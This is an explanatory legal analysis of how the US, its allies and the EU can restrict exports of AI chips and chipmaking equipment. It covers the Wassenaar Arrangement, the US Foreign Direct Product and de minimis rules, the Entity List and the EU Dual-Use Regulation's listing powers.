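# The legal powers of US allies to restrict exports of AI and semiconductor technology

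## Export controls and the countries that make advanced chips

Export controls require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, but many of these products come from other countries. A Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest chip patterns, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and German, Japanese and South Korean firms supply optics, equipment and memory that US firms cannot readily replace. Each of these firms is subject primarily to its own government's export law.

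US allies' export control laws differ from US law, and from one another, in what they let officials restrict. Allen and Goldston (2025) compared these laws for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*.

### Licences, dual-use items and control lists

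An export licence is official permission for one or more shipments. The exporter tells the licensing authority what the goods are, who will receive them and how the recipient intends to use them, and the authority grants or refuses the licence. In the United States, the authority for most commercial technology is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department.

A licence requirement comes close to a ban when officials apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. Two countries that control the same machine can therefore approve very different numbers of exports. Allen and Goldston reported in 2025 that applications to sell US-controlled chips to China generally faced a presumption of denial, while Reuters reported that Japan's 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment did not include one.

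Most of the items at issue are dual-use, which the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) defines as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Purely military equipment falls under separate lists. "Technology" here means only the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The dual-use category is awkward for products such as processors. Intel's Xeon chips ran ordinary commercial servers all over the world, but in February 2015 the US Commerce Department stopped Intel from selling them to four Chinese firms working on the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, because China was using the machine for nuclear weapons research.

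Companies and customs officers can check a product against a control list. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), for example, sorts dual-use items into numbered categories, with electronics in category 3 and computers in category 4. Entries in such lists set thresholds for measurable properties, such as speed or precision, and exporters compare their products with those thresholds.

It is hard to choose the technical property that determines which computers or chips are controlled. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes how Western governments tried several definitions of a controlled computer in the 1980s before settling on "composite theoretical performance", a measure they had invented for the purpose. No manufacturer used it, so companies had to run new measurements to learn whether their computers needed a licence. By the 1990s, performance was likely to double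 in the roughly two years between a proposal and its entry into national law, so officials had to guess where to set the limit. The problem has returned with AI chips. After the US controls of October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A year after those controls, BIS extended them to a much larger set of chips.

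### Four kinds of control

Listing an item is only one way to require a licence for it. Allen and Goldston distinguish four kinds of control, and recent US measures include an example of each.

Under a list-based control, whether an exporter must apply for a license depends on what the item is and which country it is going to. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four entries to its Commerce Control List for high-performance chips and for related chipmaking equipment and software. BIS still weighs the buyer, the destination and the purpose when it decides on an application.

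An end-use control, often called a catch-all, restricts goods because of how they will be used, even if they appear on no control list. The United States used this power only against weapons of mass destruction until October 2022, when BIS extended it to the production of advanced-node chips in China. BIS defined these as logic chips of 16 nanometres or less, DRAM (working memory) of 18 nanometres or less and NAND (storage) of 128 layers or more, and has since revised the definition. Under such a rule, an ordinary pump or valve can need a licence because of the production line it will be used on.

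An end-user control applies to exports based on who receives them. The US Entity List names companies and institutions to which exports need a licence, including Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura.

A services control restricts what people do, even when no controlled good is transferred. Since October 2022, US citizens and companies have needed a licence to support the production of advanced-node chips in China, even if all the plant's equipment is foreign-made and uncontrolled. BIS's justification, which Allen and Goldston call novel, was that such support could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

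The United States can also limit these controls to a single country and, through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, apply some of them to goods made abroad with US technology.

### The four regimes and the Wassenaar Arrangement

By contrast, US allies take most of their export controls from lists that groups of supplier states negotiate in four international regimes.

| Regime | Founded | Coverage | Participants at the end of 2023 |
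|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear materials and equipment, and related dual-use items | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | 43 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction, and related items | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use items | 42 |

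These figures come from *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter by Brockmann and Héau in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The chapter describes all four regimes as informal groups whose lists and guidelines bind participants politically but not legally. Each government must write an agreed item into its own law before the control has legal force in that country. Taiwan belongs to none of the four regimes but copies their lists into its own.

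The Wassenaar Arrangement covers chips and chipmaking equipment. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, existed to deny military and advanced goods to the Soviet bloc, an approach Wassenaar's founders gave up. Under its founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), the Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". A Wassenaar list entry therefore cannot single out China.

Allen and Goldston read the clause as a prohibition on controls that target an individual country. In practice, it restricts members less than that suggests, because the same text makes each state solely responsible for its decisions to allow or deny a transfer. A member could refuse every application to export a listed machine to China and still be within the rules. A refusal also does not bind other members. If one member approves a sale essentially identical to one that another has denied in the past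 three years, it only has to notify the other members within 60 days.

Any change to the lists needs the consensus of all 42 participating states. Proposals follow a yearly calendar, which Evans described as it stood in 2014. A government files its proposal in early March, with the new wording, a technical justification and a statement of whether countries outside the Arrangement also supply the item. National experts meet for two weeks in June and poll one another on roughly 60 proposals. They negotiate through the summer, often in smaller groups, and meet again in the autumn. The proposals they all accept go to the plenary, which in recent years has met around the start of December. Governments then amend their own lists, which takes some of them most of another year.

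A failed proposal can return the next year, but by an unspoken rule it is dropped after three years and its sponsor has to reformulate it. Allen and Goldston estimate that adding an item takes up to three years, even in favourable circumstances.

Russia is one of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members, so it can block an addition to the control list on its own. The Arrangement keeps its discussions confidential, and in January 2024 the European Commission could cite only outside reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. By June 2026 SIPRI stated as fact that Russia was vetoing new list items, and noted that several major proposals had failed since 2022. Technical objections are unlikely to explain all of these failures. One of the Arrangement's criteria for listing an item is whether non-members can supply it, and the only supplier of the most advanced lithography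 machines is in a member state.

The Wassenaar Arrangement still works in part. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but nothing on chips or the machines that make them. Governments have also used its meetings to discuss controls on semiconductors and quantum computers that some of them, and the EU, later adopted on their own. US engagement has fallen, and in March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

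Analysts disagree about what should follow. Allen and Goldston consider the regimes inadequate for US security needs and look instead to each ally's national powers. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, writing for SIPRI, warn that controls aimed at particular states for strategic advantage will erode the legitimacy of a system that also restrains the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The disagreement is about whether governments should act alone. Bromley and Maletta accept that states have the right to decide the content of their own controls, so the legal question is what each country's law allows.

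### Which country holds which part of the supply chain

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the circuit patterns of advanced AI chips. ASML also sells DUV machines, an older generation that uses deep ultraviolet light. The German company Zeiss supplies the precision optics for both. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron make equipment for coating, etching and cleaning silicon wafers. In 2023, Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

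South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are the leading producers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the processors, working from the designs of US companies such as Nvidia. The United States leads in chip design and also has large makers of chipmaking equipment, particularly for etching, deposition and inspection.

The consulting firm Accenture estimated that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its final customer. Some countries matter mainly because goods pass through them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists Malaysia and Singapore among five countries that present a higher than normal risk of diversion.

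In October 2022, a US official told Reuters that the new US export controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

### Authority, capacity and will

Two of those countries, the Netherlands and Japan, did join in part, after a delay. Both announced plans for controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan did not begin enforcement until July and the Netherlands until September. Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile equipment. According to a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by Allen and Goldston, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

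Japan and the Netherlands both acted under existing law. Japan used a 1949 statute, and the Dutch used a power in the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items. To explain cases like this, Allen and Goldston distinguish authority, capacity and will. Authority means the legal tools a government has. Capacity is the staff, budget and technology it uses to handle applications and enforce the rules. Will is its desire to use its authority and capacity for a goal, such as limiting China's access to advanced-node chips. Allen and Goldston leave open whether poor US diplomacy or allied reluctance caused the 2023 delay, but a lack of authority cannot fully explain it.

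In practice, it is hard to tell whether a government lacks the legal authority to restrict exports or the will to use it. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they reinterpreted existing laws to impose restrictions they had previously thought would require new laws. A government that says it lacks the power to restrict exports may therefore be interpreting its laws cautiously, and only the text of the statute can settle how far a bolder interpretation could go.

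Allen and Goldston's main finding on legal authority was that allied governments can generally put chips and chipmaking equipment on their own control lists, whatever the multilateral export control regimes have agreed, but lack most of the other US tools. No ally had a meaningful equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and none had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI and semiconductor firms as the United States has. Their controls on services covered only weapons of mass destruction, and their end-use controls covered little beyond those weapons and certain military uses. Only Taiwan had controls on advanced-node chips that applied to China as a whole, and those were partial.

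Yet Allen and Goldston also conclude that allies have "most or all" of the legal authority they would need to tighten restrictions on technology and services for cutting-edge AI. The two statements are consistent only if allied law is read broadly. Allen and Goldston argue that European governments, for instance, could follow BIS in treating help with advanced chip production as help with weapons of mass destruction, and so restrict it under powers they already have. They call the refusal to do so a political choice. They may be right about some statutes, but their argument depends on each country's courts and legal advisers accepting the American interpretation.

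Allen and Goldston's survey describes the law as of March 2025, when, they wrote, the EU could not itself require controls on semiconductor technology. In November 2025 the EU began adding to its common list items that the Wassenaar Arrangement had failed to agree on. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of its 2026 yearbook, traces this change to the Russian veto. US law has also changed. The survey's examples of list-based controls included an entry from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule covering AI model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. BIS never enforced that rule, announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

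## How US rules reach foreign companies and foreign-made goods

US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment rest on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation law. According to Allen and Goldston, the Act mainly codified export control powers that the government had previously drawn from emergency legislation. Its stated policy is to restrict exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of US security, and exports whose restriction would significantly further US foreign policy.

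The Act lets BIS regulate exports, keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, and restrict shipments to them. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments first, an exemption BIS used in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS can therefore move quickly. For example, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before its formal publication. Companies had until the end of that month to comply with its main provisions.

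BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations. A company first works out whether an item is "subject to" the regulations. If it is, the company checks whether the item, destination, buyer or use triggers a licence requirement. Many items subject to the regulations need no licence.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version of August 2026, makes these goods subject to US rules:

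- everything in the United States, including goods in transit between two other countries
- everything of US origin, wherever in the world it is now
- foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled US content
- foreign-made goods that someone produced with certain US technology, software or equipment

A machine made in the US remains subject to US export rules after it is sold abroad. If a firm in Singapore resells an American etching machine to a Chinese plant, the sale is a "reexport" and may need a US licence. A later sale from that plant to another Chinese company is an "in-country transfer" and may also need one. Companies must still follow their own country's law, and a licence from one government does not replace a licence required by another.

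### The Entity List and the 50% rule

According to BIS's *Entity List*, BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. It has since widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an entity has been involved in such activity or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, according to its *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024). BIS can therefore list a company for what it might do, without showing that it broke any law. In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies at once.

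Each entry on the list states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. An item that other Chinese customers can buy without a licence may need one if a listed company is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. The standard licence exceptions apply only if the entry allows them.

On its own, the Entity List covers only goods that are already subject to US regulations. A Japanese machine with no link to US technology would fall outside it. BIS extends the list to more foreign-made goods by marking some entries with numbered footnotes, each of which covers a defined set of products. BIS added the licence requirement for footnote 1 in August 2020. It created footnote 5 in December 2024 for companies that it links to China's efforts to produce advanced-node chips.

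A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not named. BIS tried to close this gap on 29 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, or 50% rule. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. If one listed company held 30% of a chip plant and another held 25%, the plant would face the same restrictions as its owners. If only one of those owners had a footnote, the footnote's restrictions on foreign-made goods would still apply to the plant.

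The rule was in force for about six weeks. On 10 November 2025 BIS suspended it for a year, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China agreed to suspend the export controls on rare earths that it had announced that October. BIS has since moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026) reported that China would also hold off enforcing a ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities for the same period.

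The 50% rule remains in the regulations but has no legal effect, and it will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again. Allies have reason to be cautious about copying US end-user controls, because a government that had adopted the same rule in October 2025 would have been enforcing it alone by mid-November.

### The end-use rule and the US persons rule

The end-use rule for advanced-node chips, in section 744.23 of the regulations, took effect on 7 October 2022, the day BIS released it. It applies if the exporter has "knowledge" that an item will help produce such chips in China. Knowledge includes having reason to know, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by not asking what a customer makes.

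Exporters still have to find out which Chinese plants make advanced chips, and many plants make several kinds of chips. In comments on the 2023 rules, companies asked the government to identify the plants publicly. BIS responded by adding more of them to the Entity List and publishing further "red flags", or warning signs that an exporter has to resolve before shipping. It also changed the definition of an advanced-node chip in December 2024 and again in January 2025.

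The end-use rule applies only to goods under US jurisdiction. If a German company sells a Chinese plant a valve that contains no American parts and was made without American technology, the rule does not apply, whatever the plant makes. The US persons rule fills part of this gap because it applies to American people and firms, such as an American engineer who helps run a Chinese chipmaker's production line.

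The legal basis for applying this rule to chips is less direct. The BIS regulation on scope lists US persons' work related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons precursors, and certain military-intelligence purposes, but not chip production. BIS instead relied on its October 2022 judgment that supporting advanced-node production in China "could involve 'support' for" uses related to weapons of mass destruction. The licence requirement took effect on 12 October, five days after the end-use rule.

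BIS reasons that advanced chips go into supercomputers and AI systems, which China could use to improve calculations for designing and testing weapons. The words "could involve" mean that BIS does not have to show that a particular plant supplies a weapons programme. The argument is reasonable for a plant that makes processors for supercomputers but much weaker for one that makes storage chips for phones, and the rule covers both. Any allied government that adopted the American reading would have to defend applying it to phone chips too.

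### The de minimis rule

The de minimis rule covers foreign-made goods with American parts inside. The exporter calculates what share of the product's value comes from controlled US content:

US share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ total value of the foreign-made product

For most destinations, including China, a foreign-made product becomes subject to US regulations if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. The threshold is 10% for a small group of countries that includes Iran and Cuba. A US part counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence for the product's destination, so the first step in BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* is to classify each US component.

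If a Japanese machine sells for $10 million and contains $2 million of controlled American parts, its US share is 20%, so the rule covers a sale to Iran but not one to China. Exporters calculate this share themselves and must keep a record of their method, including whether they used market prices or estimates based on costs. A toolmaker whose US share is 27% can get below the threshold for China by replacing a few American components, which gives foreign firms a reason to buy fewer of them.

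For some products the threshold is zero, so any qualifying US content brings them under US rules. BIS has long treated certain high-performance computers and encryption technology this way. It also set a zero threshold for a type of DUV lithography machine bound for advanced-node production, but this does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list. According to a note in the regulation, Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, in effect replacing US control of these machines with their own.

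In December 2024 BIS extended the zero threshold to a wide range of chipmaking equipment. If a specified tool bound for China contains even one US-origin chip of a type on the US control list, the chip's value no longer affects whether US rules apply.

### The Foreign Direct Product Rule

BIS cannot use the de minimis rule to control a foreign-made product that has no American parts. A processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan may have none, although TSMC etches and inspects its wafers with American machines. The Foreign Direct Product Rule, in section 734.9 of the regulations, covers products like this because companies make them with American machines.

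A foreign-made product can meet the rule's production test by being the direct product of specified US technology or software. It can also meet the test by coming from a plant that is itself a direct product of US technology, or from a plant with a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one American testing machine on a production line can be enough. Some chipmaking equipment need only contain something made in such a plant.

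Meeting the production test is only half of what the rule requires. The product must also be of a specified type and be going to a specified place, buyer or use. The consultancy Timewell (2026) counted eleven versions of the rule in October 2026, each with its own combination. These are the ones that matter most for chips:

| Version of the rule | Foreign-made goods covered | Destination, buyer or use |
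|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | Advanced AI chips and computers that contain them | Anywhere in the world |
| Supercomputer | Any item made with specified US technology or equipment | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Entity List, footnotes 1 and 4 | Any item made with specified US technology or equipment | Companies with the footnote |
| Chipmaking equipment | Specified advanced tools, including tools that contain a chip made with US equipment | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China |
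| Entity List, footnote 5 | Many other chipmaking tools, on the same terms | Companies with the footnote, and plants in the same countries that make advanced logic or DRAM chips |

BIS can also apply the rule case by case, by notifying a company that particular foreign-made goods are subject to US regulations and need a licence. An official can give this notice orally if written notice follows within two working days.

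The last two versions in the table date from December 2024. BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying tools made outside the United States with American technology, or tools that depended on chips made with it. It argued that the new versions treated these tools like the American ones it already restricted.

### A Korean etching tool with one chip

Suppose a South Korean company builds an etching tool of a type covered by entry 3B001.c on the US control list and sells it for $5 million to a Chinese factory on the Entity List. The tool has no American parts. Its control unit contains one $200 chip made in Taiwan.

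The tool is outside US jurisdiction under the ordinary de minimis rule. Even if the chip were American, it would make up 0.004% of the tool's value, below the 25% threshold.

The result changes under the chipmaking equipment version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The tool is of a specified type and is going to China, so the rule applies if the tool contains a chip from a plant that uses qualifying US equipment. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in chip plants that companies can presume any chip was made with at least one. Its guidance therefore treats the presence of a single chip as a red flag that the tool is subject to US regulations.

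In principle, the Korean company could show that its chip is an exception, but it would have to trace the chip through fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging, because BIS counts all of these as production. Few toolmakers could do this for every chip in a machine. Allen and Goldston conclude that effectively all chips in the world now count as American for this purpose.

The sale therefore needs a US licence. BIS's *Control Policy* requires one to sell this kind of tool to any Chinese buyer, so the company would need it even if the factory were not on the Entity List. If the chip were of US origin and on the US control list, the zero de minimis threshold would also bring the tool under US law.

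For less advanced tools, the footnote 5 version of the rule uses the same single-chip test, but only for sales to companies with that footnote or to plants that make advanced chips. Exporters in Country Group A:5, a BIS category that includes South Korea and most other close US allies, need a licence under footnote 5 only for equipment in entry 3B993, and only if their own government does not control it in an equivalent way. Exporters in Taiwan or Malaysia, which are outside the group, can need one for many more tools.

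The connection to the United States in this example is just a $200 part that an American machine helped to make. Nearly any modern tool meets this test, so the rule's practical limits are its product list, the destinations it covers and its exemptions.

### The exemption that leaves out South Korea

If a Dutch or Japanese company shipped the same etching tool from its home country, the equipment rule would not require a US licence. BIS exempts exporters in certain countries, unless they are Chinese companies or have a Chinese parent. The list of countries, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements*, includes Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

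In its December 2024 rule, BIS explained that the named governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the authority to control the most important chipmaking tools. That explanation stops short of a finding that they already control these tools as strictly as the United States does. The list also includes Bulgaria and Iceland, neither of which has a notable chip-equipment industry. The explanation does not account for the absence of South Korea, which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and, like other allies, can put items on its own control list.

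The BIS regulation also exempts exporters in countries that are not on the list if those countries have "equivalent controls", meaning that they have the tool on their control lists and apply the same licence review policy as the United States. The regulation does not name any countries that meet this test, but companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. If South Korea listed the etching tool and reviewed applications as BIS does, its exporters would no longer need a US licence under this rule, but they would need a Korean one and would have much the same chance of getting it.

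Countries on the named list do not have to pass this test, and some might fail it. Japan's 2023 equipment controls reportedly came without a presumption of denial, so Japan may not apply the same review policy as BIS. A Japanese toolmaker may get approval for a sale that BIS would refuse to its Korean competitor. BIS partly allows for this problem by generally reviewing applications for buyers with a footnote 5 designation case by case if a foreign-made tool that does not need a US licence can do the same job.

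The exemption covers only tools that are subject to US regulations through the equipment rule or its matching zero threshold, so a Dutch tool with more than 25% controlled US content would still need a licence. Timewell also notes that shipments from Japan have no exemption from the footnote 1 and footnote 4 versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. If the Chinese factory's Entity List entry had one of those footnotes, and the Japanese company had used qualifying American equipment to build or test the tool, the sale would still need US permission.

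The named-country exemption also depends on the exporter's location. If a Dutch toolmaker's subsidiary shipped the etching tool to China from a factory in South Korea, the exemption would not apply, even though the parent company is Dutch.

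## Who can add goods to the control list in the European Union

The European Union and its member states share the power to control exports. The Union keeps a common control list, each member state can add its own items, and national authorities decide every licence application. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts Dutch and German toolmakers from part of its equipment rule because it considers their governments able to control the same tools themselves.

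### Trade policy and national security

The EU treaties divide this power between the Union and its member states. Article 3 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives the Union exclusive competence over the common commercial policy, and Article 207 makes export policy part of it. In an area of exclusive competence, member states can legislate only if the Union lets them. But under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". A separate exemption for the arms trade, in Article 346 TFEU, does not cover dual-use goods such as chipmaking machines.

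A licence requirement for a chipmaking machine restricts trade for a security purpose, so both the Union and the member states can claim the power to impose it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this overlap in two judgments of 17 October 1995, both about German export licences.

In *Werner*, a German company wanted to sell Libya a vacuum furnace for melting and casting metal. The German authorities refused a licence on grounds of security and foreign relations. The Court held that a rule restricting exports belongs to the common commercial policy even if its purpose is security, so Germany could not treat the matter as outside EU law. However, the EU's general export regulation at the time allowed states to restrict exports for reasons of public security. The Court interpreted this broadly to include external security, and held that a serious disturbance to foreign relations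 or to the peaceful coexistence of nations can affect a state's external security.

*Leifer* was a criminal case against three men accused of sending industrial plant and chemicals to Iraq in the 1980s without licences. The Court gave the same answer on competence. It added that if an export of dual-use goods threatens public security, the government may require the applicant to show that the goods are for civil use. The government may also refuse a licence because the goods are objectively suitable for military use, depending on circumstances such as the political situation in the destination country. National courts check that the measure is proportionate.

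EU law permits a member state to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, but the state needs a security reason. Protecting its own chip industry from competitors would not qualify. The permission is still broad, because under *Leifer* a government does not have to prove that a particular Chinese factory supplies the army, and advanced chips have obvious military uses.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the EU Dual-Use Regulation, contains the current version of this permission. Its legal basis is Article 207, and according to its recitals, national measures on dual-use exports fall within the common commercial policy. It also preserves member states' separate right to act under the 2015 general export regulation, the successor to the regulation at issue in *Werner*.

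### A common list with national licences

The Dual-Use Regulation provides these routes for putting an item under control by listing it:

| Provision | Who acts | Condition | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 3 and 17 | The European Commission | Member states have accepted a commitment as members of the export control regimes, or by treaty | Exporters in all 27 member states |
| Article 9 | One member state | Public security or human rights | Exporters in that state |
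| Article 10 | A second member state | The item is on another state's published list, and there is a use of concern | Exporters that their own authority has informed |

Articles 4 and 5 deal with goods that are on no list at all.

Article 3 requires a licence to export anything in Annex I, the common list, to a destination outside the EU. Annex I applies in every member state without national legislation. General authorisations, which work as standing licences, cover many shipments to close partners such as the United States and Japan.

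For other shipments, the exporter applies to the authority of the member state where it is established. The licence is valid throughout the EU, so a Dutch company can use a Dutch licence to ship from Antwerp in Belgium. The authority has to consider the intended use, the risk of diversion, and its country's international commitments and foreign and security policy, so two member states can reach different decisions about the same machine.

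Some consultation duties limit these differences. Before granting a licence, an authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical transaction, meaning a similar item for the same end user or consignee. If one has, the authority must consult that state. It can still approve the sale, but it must notify the other states and explain its decision. A member state that sees a threat to its essential security interests can also ask another not to grant a licence. These talks are non-binding and last at most ten working days. An objection is binding only if the goods are, or will be, in the objecting state and the exporter applies for the licence in another.

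Listing an item does not ban its export. In 2024 member states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). China was the largest destination, with 25% of the value. The Commission does not decide licence applications, so it cannot write a presumption of denial into rules for the whole EU, as BIS can for the United States.

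### National lists and how other states can use them

Under Article 9, a member state may prohibit or require a licence for exports of dual-use items not listed in Annex I, for reasons of public security or human rights. It must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and give its precise reasons, but it does not need their approval. The Commission publishes the measure and cannot veto it under Article 9.

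By May 2026, 19 of the 27 member states had reported measures of this kind, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's information note on *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Several of these, such as the Bulgarian and Czech measures, are general powers to impose controls and list no items. The other measures' lists reflect very different concerns. Latvia's includes air guns and night-vision sights. Italy requires a licence to export piston engines suited to aircraft and drones to Iran, Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan. Lithuania bans a long list of goods, including all chipmaking machines, from leaving through its road crossings to non-EU countries. A French order of February 2024 covers quantum computers and equipment for designing, producing and testing advanced electronic components.

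A national list applies only to exports from the state that adopted it, but Article 10, new in 2021, allows other member states to use it too. An exporter elsewhere in the EU needs a licence if the item is on a published national list and the exporter's own authority has told the exporter that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. In Finland, for example, the foreign ministry's export control unit informs the company, according to the ministry's *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*.

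The Commission published its first compilation of national control lists on 20 October 2023, according to the European Studies Unit at the University of Liège (ESU, 2023). WorldECR's *European Commission publishes compilation of national control lists by Spain and Netherlands* (2023) reported that it contained only the Spanish and Dutch lists.

Suppose a Polish dealer agrees to sell a factory in China a used deposition tool of a type that only the Netherlands controls. Poland has reported no Article 9 measures of its own, so the dealer does not need a licence by default. The export is lawful unless the Polish authority learns of the sale and tells the dealer, before the tool leaves, that a licence is required. The Polish authority would then decide the application itself, and could approve a sale that the Dutch authorities would have refused.

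The Netherlands could try to stop the tool earlier, when it leaves for Poland. Article 11 allows a member state to require a licence for a transfer within the EU if the export would need a licence, nobody will process the goods on the way, and the seller or the authority knows that the goods are going on to a destination outside the EU. This power would not cover a sale to a dealer who had not yet found a buyer.

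These weaknesses explain why the Commission wanted to put the same items on the common list.

### How the 500 series came about

The code for each entry in Annex I shows where the control comes from. In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics, the B for production and test equipment, and the first 0 for the Wassenaar Arrangement. Entries from the missile, nuclear and Australia Group lists have a 1, 2 or 3 in that position, respectively. Since November 2025 the list has also included entries with a 5, such as 3B501, for items on which members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could not agree.

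Since its White Paper of January 2024, the Commission had been looking for a way to add items that had wide support in the regimes but were blocked by a few members. According to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, the White Paper identified a delegated act under Article 17(1) as a possible way. A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts itself, using a limited power given to it by the Parliament and the Council in law.

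In its explanatory memorandum of 8 September 2025, the European Commission wrote that the regimes had agreed few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour following its war of aggression against Ukraine. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission sent the relevant documents to the Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted national officials a week later, and adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* on 8 September. Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected within the two months allowed, and the new list took effect on 15 November.

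The process took just under six months from the member states' notification, far less than a Wassenaar proposal can need.

The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows more than twenty new entries in the series. The ones for chipmaking cover:

- equipment for lithography, dry etching, deposition and growing thin crystal layers on silicon
- masks for EUV lithography, which carry the circuit pattern, and pellicles, the thin membranes that protect them
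- scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips
- technology for making gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest chips

Other entries cover quantum computers, some integrated circuits and computers that contain those circuits.

Holland High Tech, a Dutch technology network, cited a *Financial Times* report that the Commission had acted without international consensus for the first time since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It also explained that central control would spare member states from facing outside pressure alone, as the Netherlands had over ASML.

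### Whether Article 17 allows it

Article 17 requires the Commission to amend Annex I "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes, or by ratifying treaties. The Commission therefore cannot add goods solely because it considers them dangerous.

The Commission's case rests on the word "commitments". Article 17 requires member states to have accepted a commitment as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, even if the Arrangement has not adopted the control. In May 2025, the member states declared that they had accepted such a commitment. The explanatory memorandum states that the power includes commitments member states have made as Wassenaar members that are not yet on the Arrangement's own list.

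It is unclear when such a promise counts as a commitment "as members". The Arrangement decides by consensus, and it had not accepted these items. If a declaration by the governments is enough, they could give the Commission power over any product by declaring themselves committed to controlling it, and the limit in Article 17 would have little effect. That would also raise a constitutional problem, because Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the legislature to define the content and scope of any power it delegates and to keep the essential choices.

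Other parts of the law also fit the Commission's reading badly. Under Recital 10 of the Dual-Use Regulation, member states should coordinate their responses to new technologies, then seek equivalent controls at the multilateral level. This suggests the legislature expected national measures to control these technologies in the meantime. The 2025 delegated regulation still says that Annex I "implements internationally agreed dual-use controls", which is hardly true of the 500 series.

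Cyprus is a further problem because it belongs to the EU but not to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it cannot have accepted any commitment as a Wassenaar member. The delegated regulation may allow for this by stating that the member states accepted the commitments "also as members" of the Arrangement. In any case, accepting this objection would cast equal doubt on every ordinary Wassenaar update the EU has adopted.

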